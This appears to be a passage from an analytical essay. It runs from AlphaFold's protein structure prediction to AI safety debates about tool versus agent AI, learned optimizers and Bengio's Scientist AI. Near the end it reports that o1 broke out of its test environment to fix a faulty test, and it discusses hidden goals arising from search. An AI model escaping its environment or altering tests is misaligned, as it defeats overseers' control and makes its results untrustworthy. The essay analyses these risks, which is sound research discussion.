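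The sequences that remain tend to have a *funnel-shaped energy landscape*. If every shape is a point on a map and its energy is the height, most downhill paths lead to the same deep valley, with only small dips on the way. In the extreme case where each of the 198 angles could settle independently, 3 × 198 = 594 trials would be enough. Real proteins are less simple, but in 1992 Robert Zwanzig and colleagues calculated that a small energy penalty for wrong local settings would cut the search from longer than the age of the universe to a realistic folding time.

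### From related sequences to a structure

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 makes heavy use of the record that evolution has left. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a system that works in five stages:

1. A database search finds proteins with related sequences and lines them up so that matching positions share a column. One of the databases covers 2.2 billion sequences.
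2. The network sets up two arrays of vectors, one with an entry for every position in every sequence, the other with an entry for every pair of positions.
3. A series of 48 *Evoformer* blocks updates both arrays and passes information between them.
4. A *structure module* turns the result into coordinates for the atoms.
5. *Recycling* feeds the output back into the network for up to three more passes with the same weights.

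Related sequences help because positions that touch tend to change together. Suppose positions 12 and 57 touch, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 12 makes the two repel, and a mutation that reverses the charge at position 57 restores the attraction. If most relatives have both changes or neither, the two positions are probably close in the folded protein, although they are 45 places apart in the chain.

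The Evoformer combines such clues by considering positions in threes. If A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B and B is 6 from C, then A is at most 11 from C. Each block therefore updates the entry for a pair of positions with information about how both relate to every third position. This allows information to spread along a long chain in a few blocks. The parallel method for graph connectivity described earlier follows the same pattern.

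AlphaFold 2's structure module treats the residues as separate pieces that all start at the same point. Its layers move every piece at once, and the chain can break along the way, so they can correct all parts of the structure in parallel. A simulation has to keep the chain intact, so moving one part drags others with it.

With three recycles, the data passes through 4 × 48 = 192 Evoformer blocks. The number is the same for every protein, so a longer chain only adds computation within each block. Jumper and colleagues measured run times of 0.6 minutes for 256 residues and 2.1 hours for 2,500, about 210 times as long for about ten times the length.

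Jumper and colleagues entered AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in which groups predict structures that experimenters have not yet published. Its median backbone error, excluding the worst-fitting 5% of residues, was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

### How many blocks a prediction needs

To see when the network finds a protein's structure, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks, which gave them 192 intermediate structures per protein. For LmrP, which has 408 residues, the network found the right structure within the first few blocks. ORF8, a protein of the COVID-19 virus, has only 106 residues but needed nearly all 192. The network rearranged the protein's parts several times before it settled on a good structure. That structure scored 87.0 out of 100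 on CASP's main accuracy measure, according to slides from DeepMind (2020).

Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), in *Match and Correct*, looked for the same process in 552 proteins using OpenFold, an open-source reproduction of AlphaFold 2, without recycling. At each block, they estimated the distances between residues from the network's vectors and used those distances to build a structure. They compared each structure with the final prediction by *TM-score*, which runs from 0 to 1; scores above 0.5 usually indicate the same overall fold. The average score passed 0.5 by block 9 and 0.7 by block 18, changed little over the middle blocks, then rose again near the end. They included only proteins that OpenFold predicts well, which leaves out the hardest cases.

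Researchers disagree about how much recycling adds. Jumper and colleagues write that it "contributes markedly to accuracy". AlQuraishi, who had reviewed their work for publication, interpreted their experiments differently in the post *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021). On that reading, a version without recycling did nearly as well if it kept the structure module's geometric attention, which has only eight layers. Accuracy fell considerably when both were removed, most of all for proteins with few known relatives. A commenter on the post read the same chart as showing a large drop from removing recycling alone.

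Later studies of another model, ESMFold, suggest that the benefit depends on the protein. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) reports that one of ESMFold's main internal representations hardly changes after the first recycle. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) compared the predicted structures. Those for proteins with fewer than 100 residues mostly settled after one recycle, but those for longer proteins kept changing over several. The extra passes add total work as well as serial steps, so these results don't show whether longer proteins need the additional work or the additional serial steps.

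*recAMPLIFY* (2026) describes a protein language model that repeats its layers. Repeating them raised its accuracy at recognizing folds from 56.8% to 69.6%, but a version trained with a fixed number of repetitions could get worse when it repeated its layers more times than in training.

### A learned energy function

AlphaFold 2 needs related sequences to do well, although a real protein folds without them. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, suggested that the network has learned an approximate energy function, which measures how well a sequence fits a shape, but can't search the full range of shapes for the best one. In their explanation, the related sequences provide a starting point near the right shape, and the later layers then adjust it toward lower energy.

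To test this, Roney and Ovchinnikov took 133 proteins and thousands of candidate structures for each, some nearly right and some badly wrong. They gave AlphaFold 2 one protein's sequence and one candidate at a time, with no related sequences. They supplied the candidate as a template, an input meant for known structures, and blanked out the template's sequence. The network then returned a structure and two estimates of that structure's accuracy. They scored the candidate by multiplying together the two estimates and the similarity between the candidate and the returned structure.

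| Method | Rank correlation with true quality | Average TM-score of top choice |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, an earlier network | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta, an energy function designed by hand | 0.760 | 0.901 |

Without a template or related sequences, AlphaFold 2's predictions for these proteins had an average TM-score of only 0.408. It could therefore identify good structures that it could not generate, much as checking a solution to a SAT formula is easier than finding one. Memorization of the training data can't explain the result, because the method also ranked candidates better than every competing method on proteins from the 2020 CASP round.

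A second experiment added search. One copy of AlphaFold 2 predicted structures, another scored them, and an optimizer repeatedly altered the first copy's input to raise the score. This improved the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins, compared with running AlphaFold 2 normally without related sequences. For others, the optimizer got stuck on poor structures that also had low scores. These results support the idea that the network is better at scoring structures than at searching for them.

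ORF8's repeated rearrangements fit the proposal less well, because they look more like a wide search than a short move downhill. AlQuraishi speculates that when a protein has few relatives, the later layers do look for fragments that fit together, though nobody has shown this. Khire and colleagues describe a rival view, which Jeffrey Skolnick and colleagues proposed in 2021, that the network mainly recognizes which known type of fold a sequence belongs to and then makes small geometric corrections. The overall fold appears early in OpenFold, which is consistent with both the proposal and this rival view.

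Even if the network has learned an energy function, it may be accurate only near structures like those it trained on. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* found that AlphaFold's scores tracked the measured strength of various proteins' binding to the protein LC8, but concluded that the learned function probably resembles the natural one only near its low points. That may be enough for Roney and Ovchinnikov's purposes, since they use "energy" for any function whose best value is near the true structure and do not claim that it equals the physical energy.

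### Few relatives, second folds and altered binding sites

AlphaFold 2's clearest weakness is its dependence on related protein sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy falls substantially when the typical position in a protein is covered by fewer than about 30 related sequences, while going beyond 100 adds little. They suspect that the network needs these sequences to find the rough structure early on, but not to refine it.

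Antibodies raise a similar problem because they have not evolved alongside their targets, such as virus proteins, over millions of years. Their sequences therefore contain few matching changes to show where the two touch. CASP16, the 2024 round, had many targets of this kind. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the targets involving several chains were very difficult, and that each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. Groups did far better on single protein units. For every such target, at least one group predicted the overall fold correctly, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*.

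Some proteins have two stable folds. Lymphotactin, a human immune protein, switches between two unrelated ones. In 2022, Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold 2 on 98 fold-switching proteins and found that 94% of its predictions matched one known structure but not the other. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) treats this as a general weakness. We would expect this from AlphaFold 2's training, which rewards predicting the structure most likely to appear in the public database of solved proteins.

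AlphaFold 2 can sometimes predict a fold-switching protein's second fold if its input favors that fold. Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues sorted the related sequences of some of these proteins into groups, ran the network on each group separately, and obtained both folds. Researchers still dispute why this works, but the method added no layers to the network, so a lack of depth had not prevented it from predicting both folds of those proteins.

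Tests of later models found a more basic failure. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind other molecules, such as drugs and DNA. In 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill gave it and three similar models an enzyme that binds ATP, which cells use to carry energy. In one version, they changed the residues that touch the ATP to glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the ATP in place. In another, they changed them to phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. The models still tended to put the ATP in its original place.

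An accurate energy function would have reflected those changes. The models had apparently learned where ATP sits in enzymes of this family, and the rest of the sequence still resembled those enzymes. This is a failure of amortization, since training had covered natural enzymes but not ones with a ruined pocket. A similar problem affects drug design. In announcing its 17th round, CASP (2026) noted that predictions in this area often fall short of experimental accuracy, especially when few similar cases are known. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) also list the effects of mutations among the things that are still hard to model.

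### Many samples and newer systems

Searching at inference time can make up for part of what a network failed to learn in training. AlphaFold's predictions vary with its random choices, so researchers can generate thousands of structures and keep the one with the best confidence score. As with repeated guesses at a solution to a SAT formula, more samples make it more likely that one is right, but the confidence score is only an estimate, so the top-scoring structure may be wrong. The samples can be generated in parallel, so this method adds total computation but no depth.

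The best groups at CASP16 generated large numbers of samples and clearly outperformed default AlphaFold 2 and 3 on complexes. They also improved the alignments of related sequences and sometimes modelled only part of a protein, so sampling does not account for the whole gain. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* recommends heavy sampling, which takes much more computation, for individual cases where other approaches have failed.

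CASP's organizers wrote that the 2024 results suggested a plateau. Newer models have since improved on one of the weakest areas. AlphaFold 3's published success rate is 47.9% on 172 contacts between antibodies and their targets. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports 76.1% for OpenDDE, 71.1% for ESMFold2 and 67.1% for Protenix-v2 on the same contacts. Although the comparison is the company's own and takes AlphaFold 3's score from earlier work instead of rerunning the model, the gaps of 19 to 28 points are large.

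The results of the 2026 round, CASP17, came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first for single proteins and for immune complexes, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026). Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and then evaluates the candidates to choose among them, so the leading entry in these categories still combined trained networks with a search over their outputs.

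General-purpose coding agents are much worse at this kind of selection. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well when they could use databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they couldn't. They were barely better than chance at choosing among their own attempts, so extra attempts would have helped them little.

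### What the networks predict

AlphaFold 2 and its successors largely solve the problem of predicting a natural protein's final shape, which is separate from predicting how the protein folds into it. In 2022, Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane compared the intermediate structures from AlphaFold 2 and seven other predictors with experimental data on how proteins fold. The predictors were worse at predicting folding pathways than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length, and their intermediate structures did not match those seen in experiments. Leaving out the intermediate steps of folding is part of why the prediction takes little computation.

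These systems also do not solve the problem that Crescenzi and colleagues proved hard, finding the lowest-energy shape of any given chain. Most random sequences have no funnel, no single stable shape to predict, and no evolutionary relatives to compare. Proteins that researchers design from scratch have no natural relatives either, yet AlphaFold 2 often predicts them well from the sequence alone. Designers aim for very stable, regular folds, so these chains tend to have even smoother funnels than natural ones. Accurate prediction therefore depends less on whether a protein is natural than on whether its chain folds easily into a shape like those in the training data.

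## Which valuable questions need sequential search

AlphaFold can answer a valuable question without a long search because evolution and decades of experiments had already produced much of the information it needs. The number of other valuable questions like this matters for an old dispute in AI safety about oracles. If training can prepare a system for most of the questions people care about, its designers may not need to build anything that searches or plans. They would need to do so for questions that require a search when asked.

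### Tools that only answer

Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for AI "tools" in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organization. His model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the user the best one. Karnofsky describes a tool as a program that calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and then explains the result to the user. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the action.

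This argument requires that programmers can separate choosing an action from executing it, as Karnofsky thought they could in nearly all software of the time. It also requires the program to follow fixed instructions when it explains its choice, so that it isn't choosing its words to maximize anything. Karnofsky's tool does search, but on this view it is safer than an agent because it explains the result instead of acting on it.

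Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, objected to both steps. On a hard problem, no program can score every possible action. Anyone can check whether a series of moves solves a Rubik's cube, but the cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and it took researchers 30 years to prove that 20 moves are always enough. To plan better than people can, a tool would have to invent its own search methods.

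Yudkowsky's other objection was that a hard answer needs an explanation, and finding a good explanation is another search. A chess program's full reason for a move may be a tree of billions of positions, which nobody can read. If the program chooses a summary by predicting its effect on the user, it is optimizing what the user believes. This objection applies only to programs that choose explanations this way, but a designer who wants clear explanations has a reason to build such a program.

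Gwern argues more broadly in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will also be better at answering questions. An agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can also choose which parts of the input to examine, how long to keep computing, and which data or experiments would teach it most. Gwern also sees economic pressure to remove human reviewers, because if a reviewer takes up half the time of every decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed.

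The first part of Gwern's argument shows that agents are no worse at answering, but not that they are much better. The second part uses such a broad idea of action that it includes a network's choice to run its layers ten more times, which requires no aims about the outside world. Gwern also points out that AlphaGo reached professional strength from human games and became superhuman through self-play. But the self-play happened during training, so it doesn't show that the finished network has to act on its own.

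### When training favours search

Training might produce a network that searches even if its designers don't build a search into it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an *optimizer* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They ask when training would favour an optimizer over a network that applies ready-made rules.

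Their simple model measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has *P* bits to spend on *N* situations that each need a completely different response. It can spend *f*(*x*) of them on giving the network the ability to do *x* bits of search in whatever situation it meets, and divide the rest among the situations. The total for each situation is

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

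Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each bit of search ability takes 20 bits of training. With 10 situations, ready-made rules provide 100 bits for each situation, while devoting all the training to search provides 50. With 100 situations, the rules provide 10 bits for each, and search still provides 50. Search provides more than the rules when there are more than 20 situations.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its assumption that situations have nothing in common is especially unrealistic. A rule that covers many situations at once would favour ready-made responses. They also note that *x* is limited because a network can do only so much computation when it runs. In a transformer that answers immediately, depth is part of that limit. They expect a penalty on running time to favour rules worked out during training, and they speculate that the smallest or shallowest circuit for a problem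 is never an optimizer.

They also thought that a network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. The searchless networks described earlier play very well in a single pass, so a full tree search seems less necessary, though these networks may still look a few moves ahead.

### Designs without open-ended aims

One response is to keep *N* small by giving each system a narrow task. K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that many AI services with bounded tasks could together provide the abilities people want from a general agent. A service may still search, as a route planner does, but only within its task. The argument depends on whether hard jobs, including deciding what to try next, can be divided into such tasks.

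*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a two-part system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories and weight them by simplicity and fit to the data. The other would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions.

Calculating an exact average usually takes too much computation. To find the probability that it rained, given that the grass is wet, the system has to consider every other possible cause, such as snow or a sprinkler, in every combination. With 30 possible causes that are each present or absent, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. Bengio and colleagues would amortize this computation by training a network to estimate the result, and they accept that the immediate answer will sometimes be poor. For harder questions, they would let the system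 generate explanations and arguments before it answers.

Scientist AI therefore still needs search, but does much of it during training. Training can also miss a good theory. Bengio and colleagues compare it to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter, where you can never be sure you have found them all. They claim that a system can search for good explanations without having a goal of changing anything, not that it can answer hard questions without search.

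### Five kinds of question

How much search a question needs depends on whether past cases cover it, whether people can easily check an answer, and how many steps must happen in order. The table gives a rough assessment of five kinds of question.

| Question | Covered by past cases? | Cheap to check? | Chain of dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis or forecast | Usually | Often only with more tests or by waiting | Usually short |
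| Design with a cheap test | Partly | Yes | Short for each candidate |
| Proof of an open conjecture | The methods may be, but not the answer | Yes, in a form a computer can check | Unknown |
| Exact result of a long simulation | Only if the system has regularities | Usually not | As long as the simulation, if it has no shortcut |
| Input that produces a given code | No | Yes | Short for each guess |

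Diagnosis and forecasting suit amortization best. Most patients have conditions that many others have had, and learned hurricane forecasts succeed because most storms resemble earlier ones. Doctors often order tests one after another, but the delay comes from the laboratory, not from a long computation. Amortization is weakest on a new disease or an event unlike any in the training data, and extra serial steps may not help there either.

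An engineer can test many designs at once and keep the best, much like making repeated guesses at a solution to a SAT formula. More serial steps help when each round of designs improves on the last. Some mathematical questions are of this kind. The Jacobian conjecture says that a certain type of polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, found a counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. To check a counterexample, a person only needs to compute one determinant and find two inputs with the same output.

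Outputting the answer to a single conjecture takes no circuit depth. The conjecture is either true or false, so a circuit that always outputs "true" or one that always outputs "false" is right. The difficulty is knowing which, and that takes a proof. Theorems about circuits concern families of problems that grow without limit, such as finding a proof of at most *n* lines for any given statement. That problem is NP-complete, so its main obstacle is the total amount of computation. We can't infer from this how long a search any one conjecture needs.

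A long simulation with no shortcut has to be run one step at a time, but its steps can be checked in parallel. If a 1,000-step simulation comes with every intermediate state, 1,000 people can each check one step at the same time. This doesn't reduce the total work, and someone has to store every state. People may also be satisfied with a coarser answer, as with the traffic model described earlier.

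Cryptographers build some functions so that nobody can work backwards from the output. SHA-256 turns any file into a code of 256 bits, and the only known way to find a file with a chosen code takes around 2²⁵⁶ guesses. Examples from the past don't help, and each guess is quick to test. Extra layers would be almost useless here, because the problem is the number of guesses and not the length of any one of them. (Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists.)

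Other functions are hard because they are serial. In 1999, the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle called LCS35. Solving it meant squaring a number about 80 trillion times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed 616-digit number. Rivest expected this to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary processor. No known method would have made the work faster by using more processors, although someone who knew the factors of the 616-digit number could have finished in a few thousand multiplications. The puzzle is the clearest example of a question that needs serial steps, but Rivest designed it that way.

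### The Navier–Stokes search

The length of the chain of serial steps is least clear for open conjectures, and the first good evidence about large searches to settle them came in 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For decades, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took about 88 hours to prove that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Writing and checking the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, took another 17 hours.

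The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens over the 88 hours, an average of 13 million each, or about 41 tokens per second. A single agent working at that speed would have needed a century. Agents could continue one another's reasoning through the 2.7 million messages they exchanged, but every token in a chain of reasoning still took time to write. If all the agents wrote at about the same speed, no chain of dependent tokens was much longer than 13 million, about one ten-thousandth of the total.

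Most of the effort was therefore parallel. OpenAI had separate groups try to prove and disprove that flows stay smooth, and many ideas presumably led nowhere, so the part that had to happen in order may have been far shorter than 13 million tokens. But 13 million tokens is much more than could fit into a single forward pass, and the agents used one another's results as they went.

The agents also built on earlier work. They could read a stored copy of the internet, and during the effort OpenAI gave them a solution to a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents had found that solution in about 50 hours, or roughly 5,000 agent-hours, compared with 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's researchers used its coding tool, Codex, to collect useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the others.

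Human mathematicians had supplied the approach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations with an irregular outside force, and the main remaining difficulty was to make the force smooth. The agents' tokens therefore account for only part of the search behind the proof. A better-chosen search might also have needed far fewer tokens, but nobody has tested this by repeating the effort with 100 agents or with one agent running for longer.

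### Riemann, Fermat and elliptic curves

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, an infinite set of points, all lie on one line. It has consequences for how the prime numbers are spaced. In August 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased Claude model to prove it. The model failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous lower bound of 41.6%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model tried 650 unsuccessful ideas, then coordinated about 60 subagents, and wrote 31 million tokens in all. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

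Alpöge released a full proof, found with Claude, on November 20. This search was less automatic than OpenAI's. Alpöge guided it from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a contrast between these months of repeated, expert-guided work and 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. However, a single prompt can start a long search, so the number of prompts is a poor measure of the number of steps.

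The proof had about 17 million lines of Lean, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all four of Rubinstein's computer checks had finished without errors by the next day. Checking the proof was much quicker than finding it, though someone can know that a proof is correct without understanding it.

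Five days after the release, a version with about 76,000 lines appeared, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. So the first proof a search finds may be far longer than necessary. But a short proof can still take a long search to find, just as a four-digit code can take thousands of attempts to guess. The shorter version also came after the longer one had shown that the approach worked.

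A plan's effect on the work is clearer in another project from August, in which Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic says this took a little under two weeks and about six billion output tokens. The agents divided the proof into 29,511 theorems in a shared graph of their dependencies. They largely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof, so they could state many of the intermediate theorems in advance.

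Mathematicians can work in parallel on results that depend on each other logically, even when the chain of results is long. If theorem B relies on theorem A, one agent can prove that A implies B while another proves A. This requires somebody to already know that A is the right statement to prove. With an open conjecture, mathematicians often discover what A should be by failing to prove something else, and that discovery is harder to do in parallel.

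The search for elliptic curves of high *rank* is closer to design with a quick test. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and its rank measures how many independent families of fractions solve it. In 2024, Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve with a rank of at least 29, one more than Elkies's record from 2006. Both records came from searching a collection of curves that all have fairly high rank for members with even higher rank.

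Finding the right collection of elliptic curves may take a long chain of thought, but testing them for high rank does not, and computers can test different curves at the same time. A mathematician can check a record rank by substituting 29 solutions into the curve's equation and computing a determinant to confirm that they are independent. Whether ranks have an upper limit remains an open question, and settling it needs a proof rather than more testing.

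### Ways to avoid a search

Developers can train the next model on the results of a search, much as policy networks learn from tree search. If a search proved the Riemann hypothesis, a model trained on the proof could state in a single pass that the hypothesis is true, and might use the proof's new methods on related problems. The trade-offs between training and search compute measured in board games suggest that this can save compute overall when many later questions resemble the old ones. But someone still has to run the first search, and training on its result helps less with a conjecture that needs a different idea.

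New questions are the hardest case for an oracle that relies on amortization. People value an answer partly because nobody has it yet, which also makes the training data less likely to contain it. But a network may still be able to answer a new question if the answer follows from familiar patterns. For example, a patient's exact combination of symptoms may be new even though the network has seen each symptom and each disease many times.

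A person can also run the search and use the AI only for small questions, as Alpöge partly did with Claude. The person chooses what to try next, so the system needs neither a long-term plan nor a memory of the whole project. This is slower. Someone who takes a minute to read each answer and ask the next question can get through about 5,300 questions in 88 hours without sleep. That may be enough for a conjecture if the person has a good plan, but not for 13 million dependent tokens, let alone 80 trillion squarings. The person also has less control if they just approve whatever the system suggests next.

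Perhaps most of the value lies in questions that don't need sequential search. A billion routine answers worth ten cents each are worth $100 million. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates that the Navier–Stokes search cost several million dollars, and Quanta Magazine notes that such results have no immediate practical consequences. An oracle that answered only ordinary questions about medicine, law, repairs and software could be extremely valuable. But a single new drug or material can be worth billions of dollars, and the methods developed for a useless theorem sometimes prove useful. Gwern's economic argument depends heavily on how value divides between the two kinds of question, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

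### Serial steps without a planner

Even when a question needs a long sequential computation, the system that answers it need not be a planner with goals. Fabrot's computer took 80 trillion dependent steps without comparing any alternatives. A simulation also takes many steps without choosing between options.

Search adds alternatives and a way to score them, but the score can measure something very narrow. An agent searching for a proof needs an objective such as "a proof that Lean accepts", and it may plan which lemma to try first. It doesn't need to predict people's reactions or prefer one future of the world over another. A system that searches for the cheapest way to manufacture a drug does have to model the world, but it can still stop after describing the best plan, as Karnofsky proposed. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system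 to have coherent goals.

The worry is that these things may occur together in practice. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan will consider every resource its user has, and one of the most powerful is the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI act. A user could refuse, but might not when under pressure from competitors. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective also tends to make them more driven. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

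That example shows that a model trained to solve hard problems can take actions its developers did not intend. It doesn't isolate the effect of serial steps, because o1 had also received rewards for success and had access to tools. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare the actions of models that have the same number of reasoning steps but different training and tool access.

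Bengio and colleagues' design faces a related difficulty because one of its safeguards against hidden goals is to avoid persistent recurrence, meaning loops that keep feeding a system's outputs or internal state back into it. A long sequential search needs such a loop at least until the answer is ready. If a question takes a few seconds, a designer can erase everything afterwards and lose little. But a search that runs for 88 hours has to keep its intermediate results and its record of what to try next the whole time.
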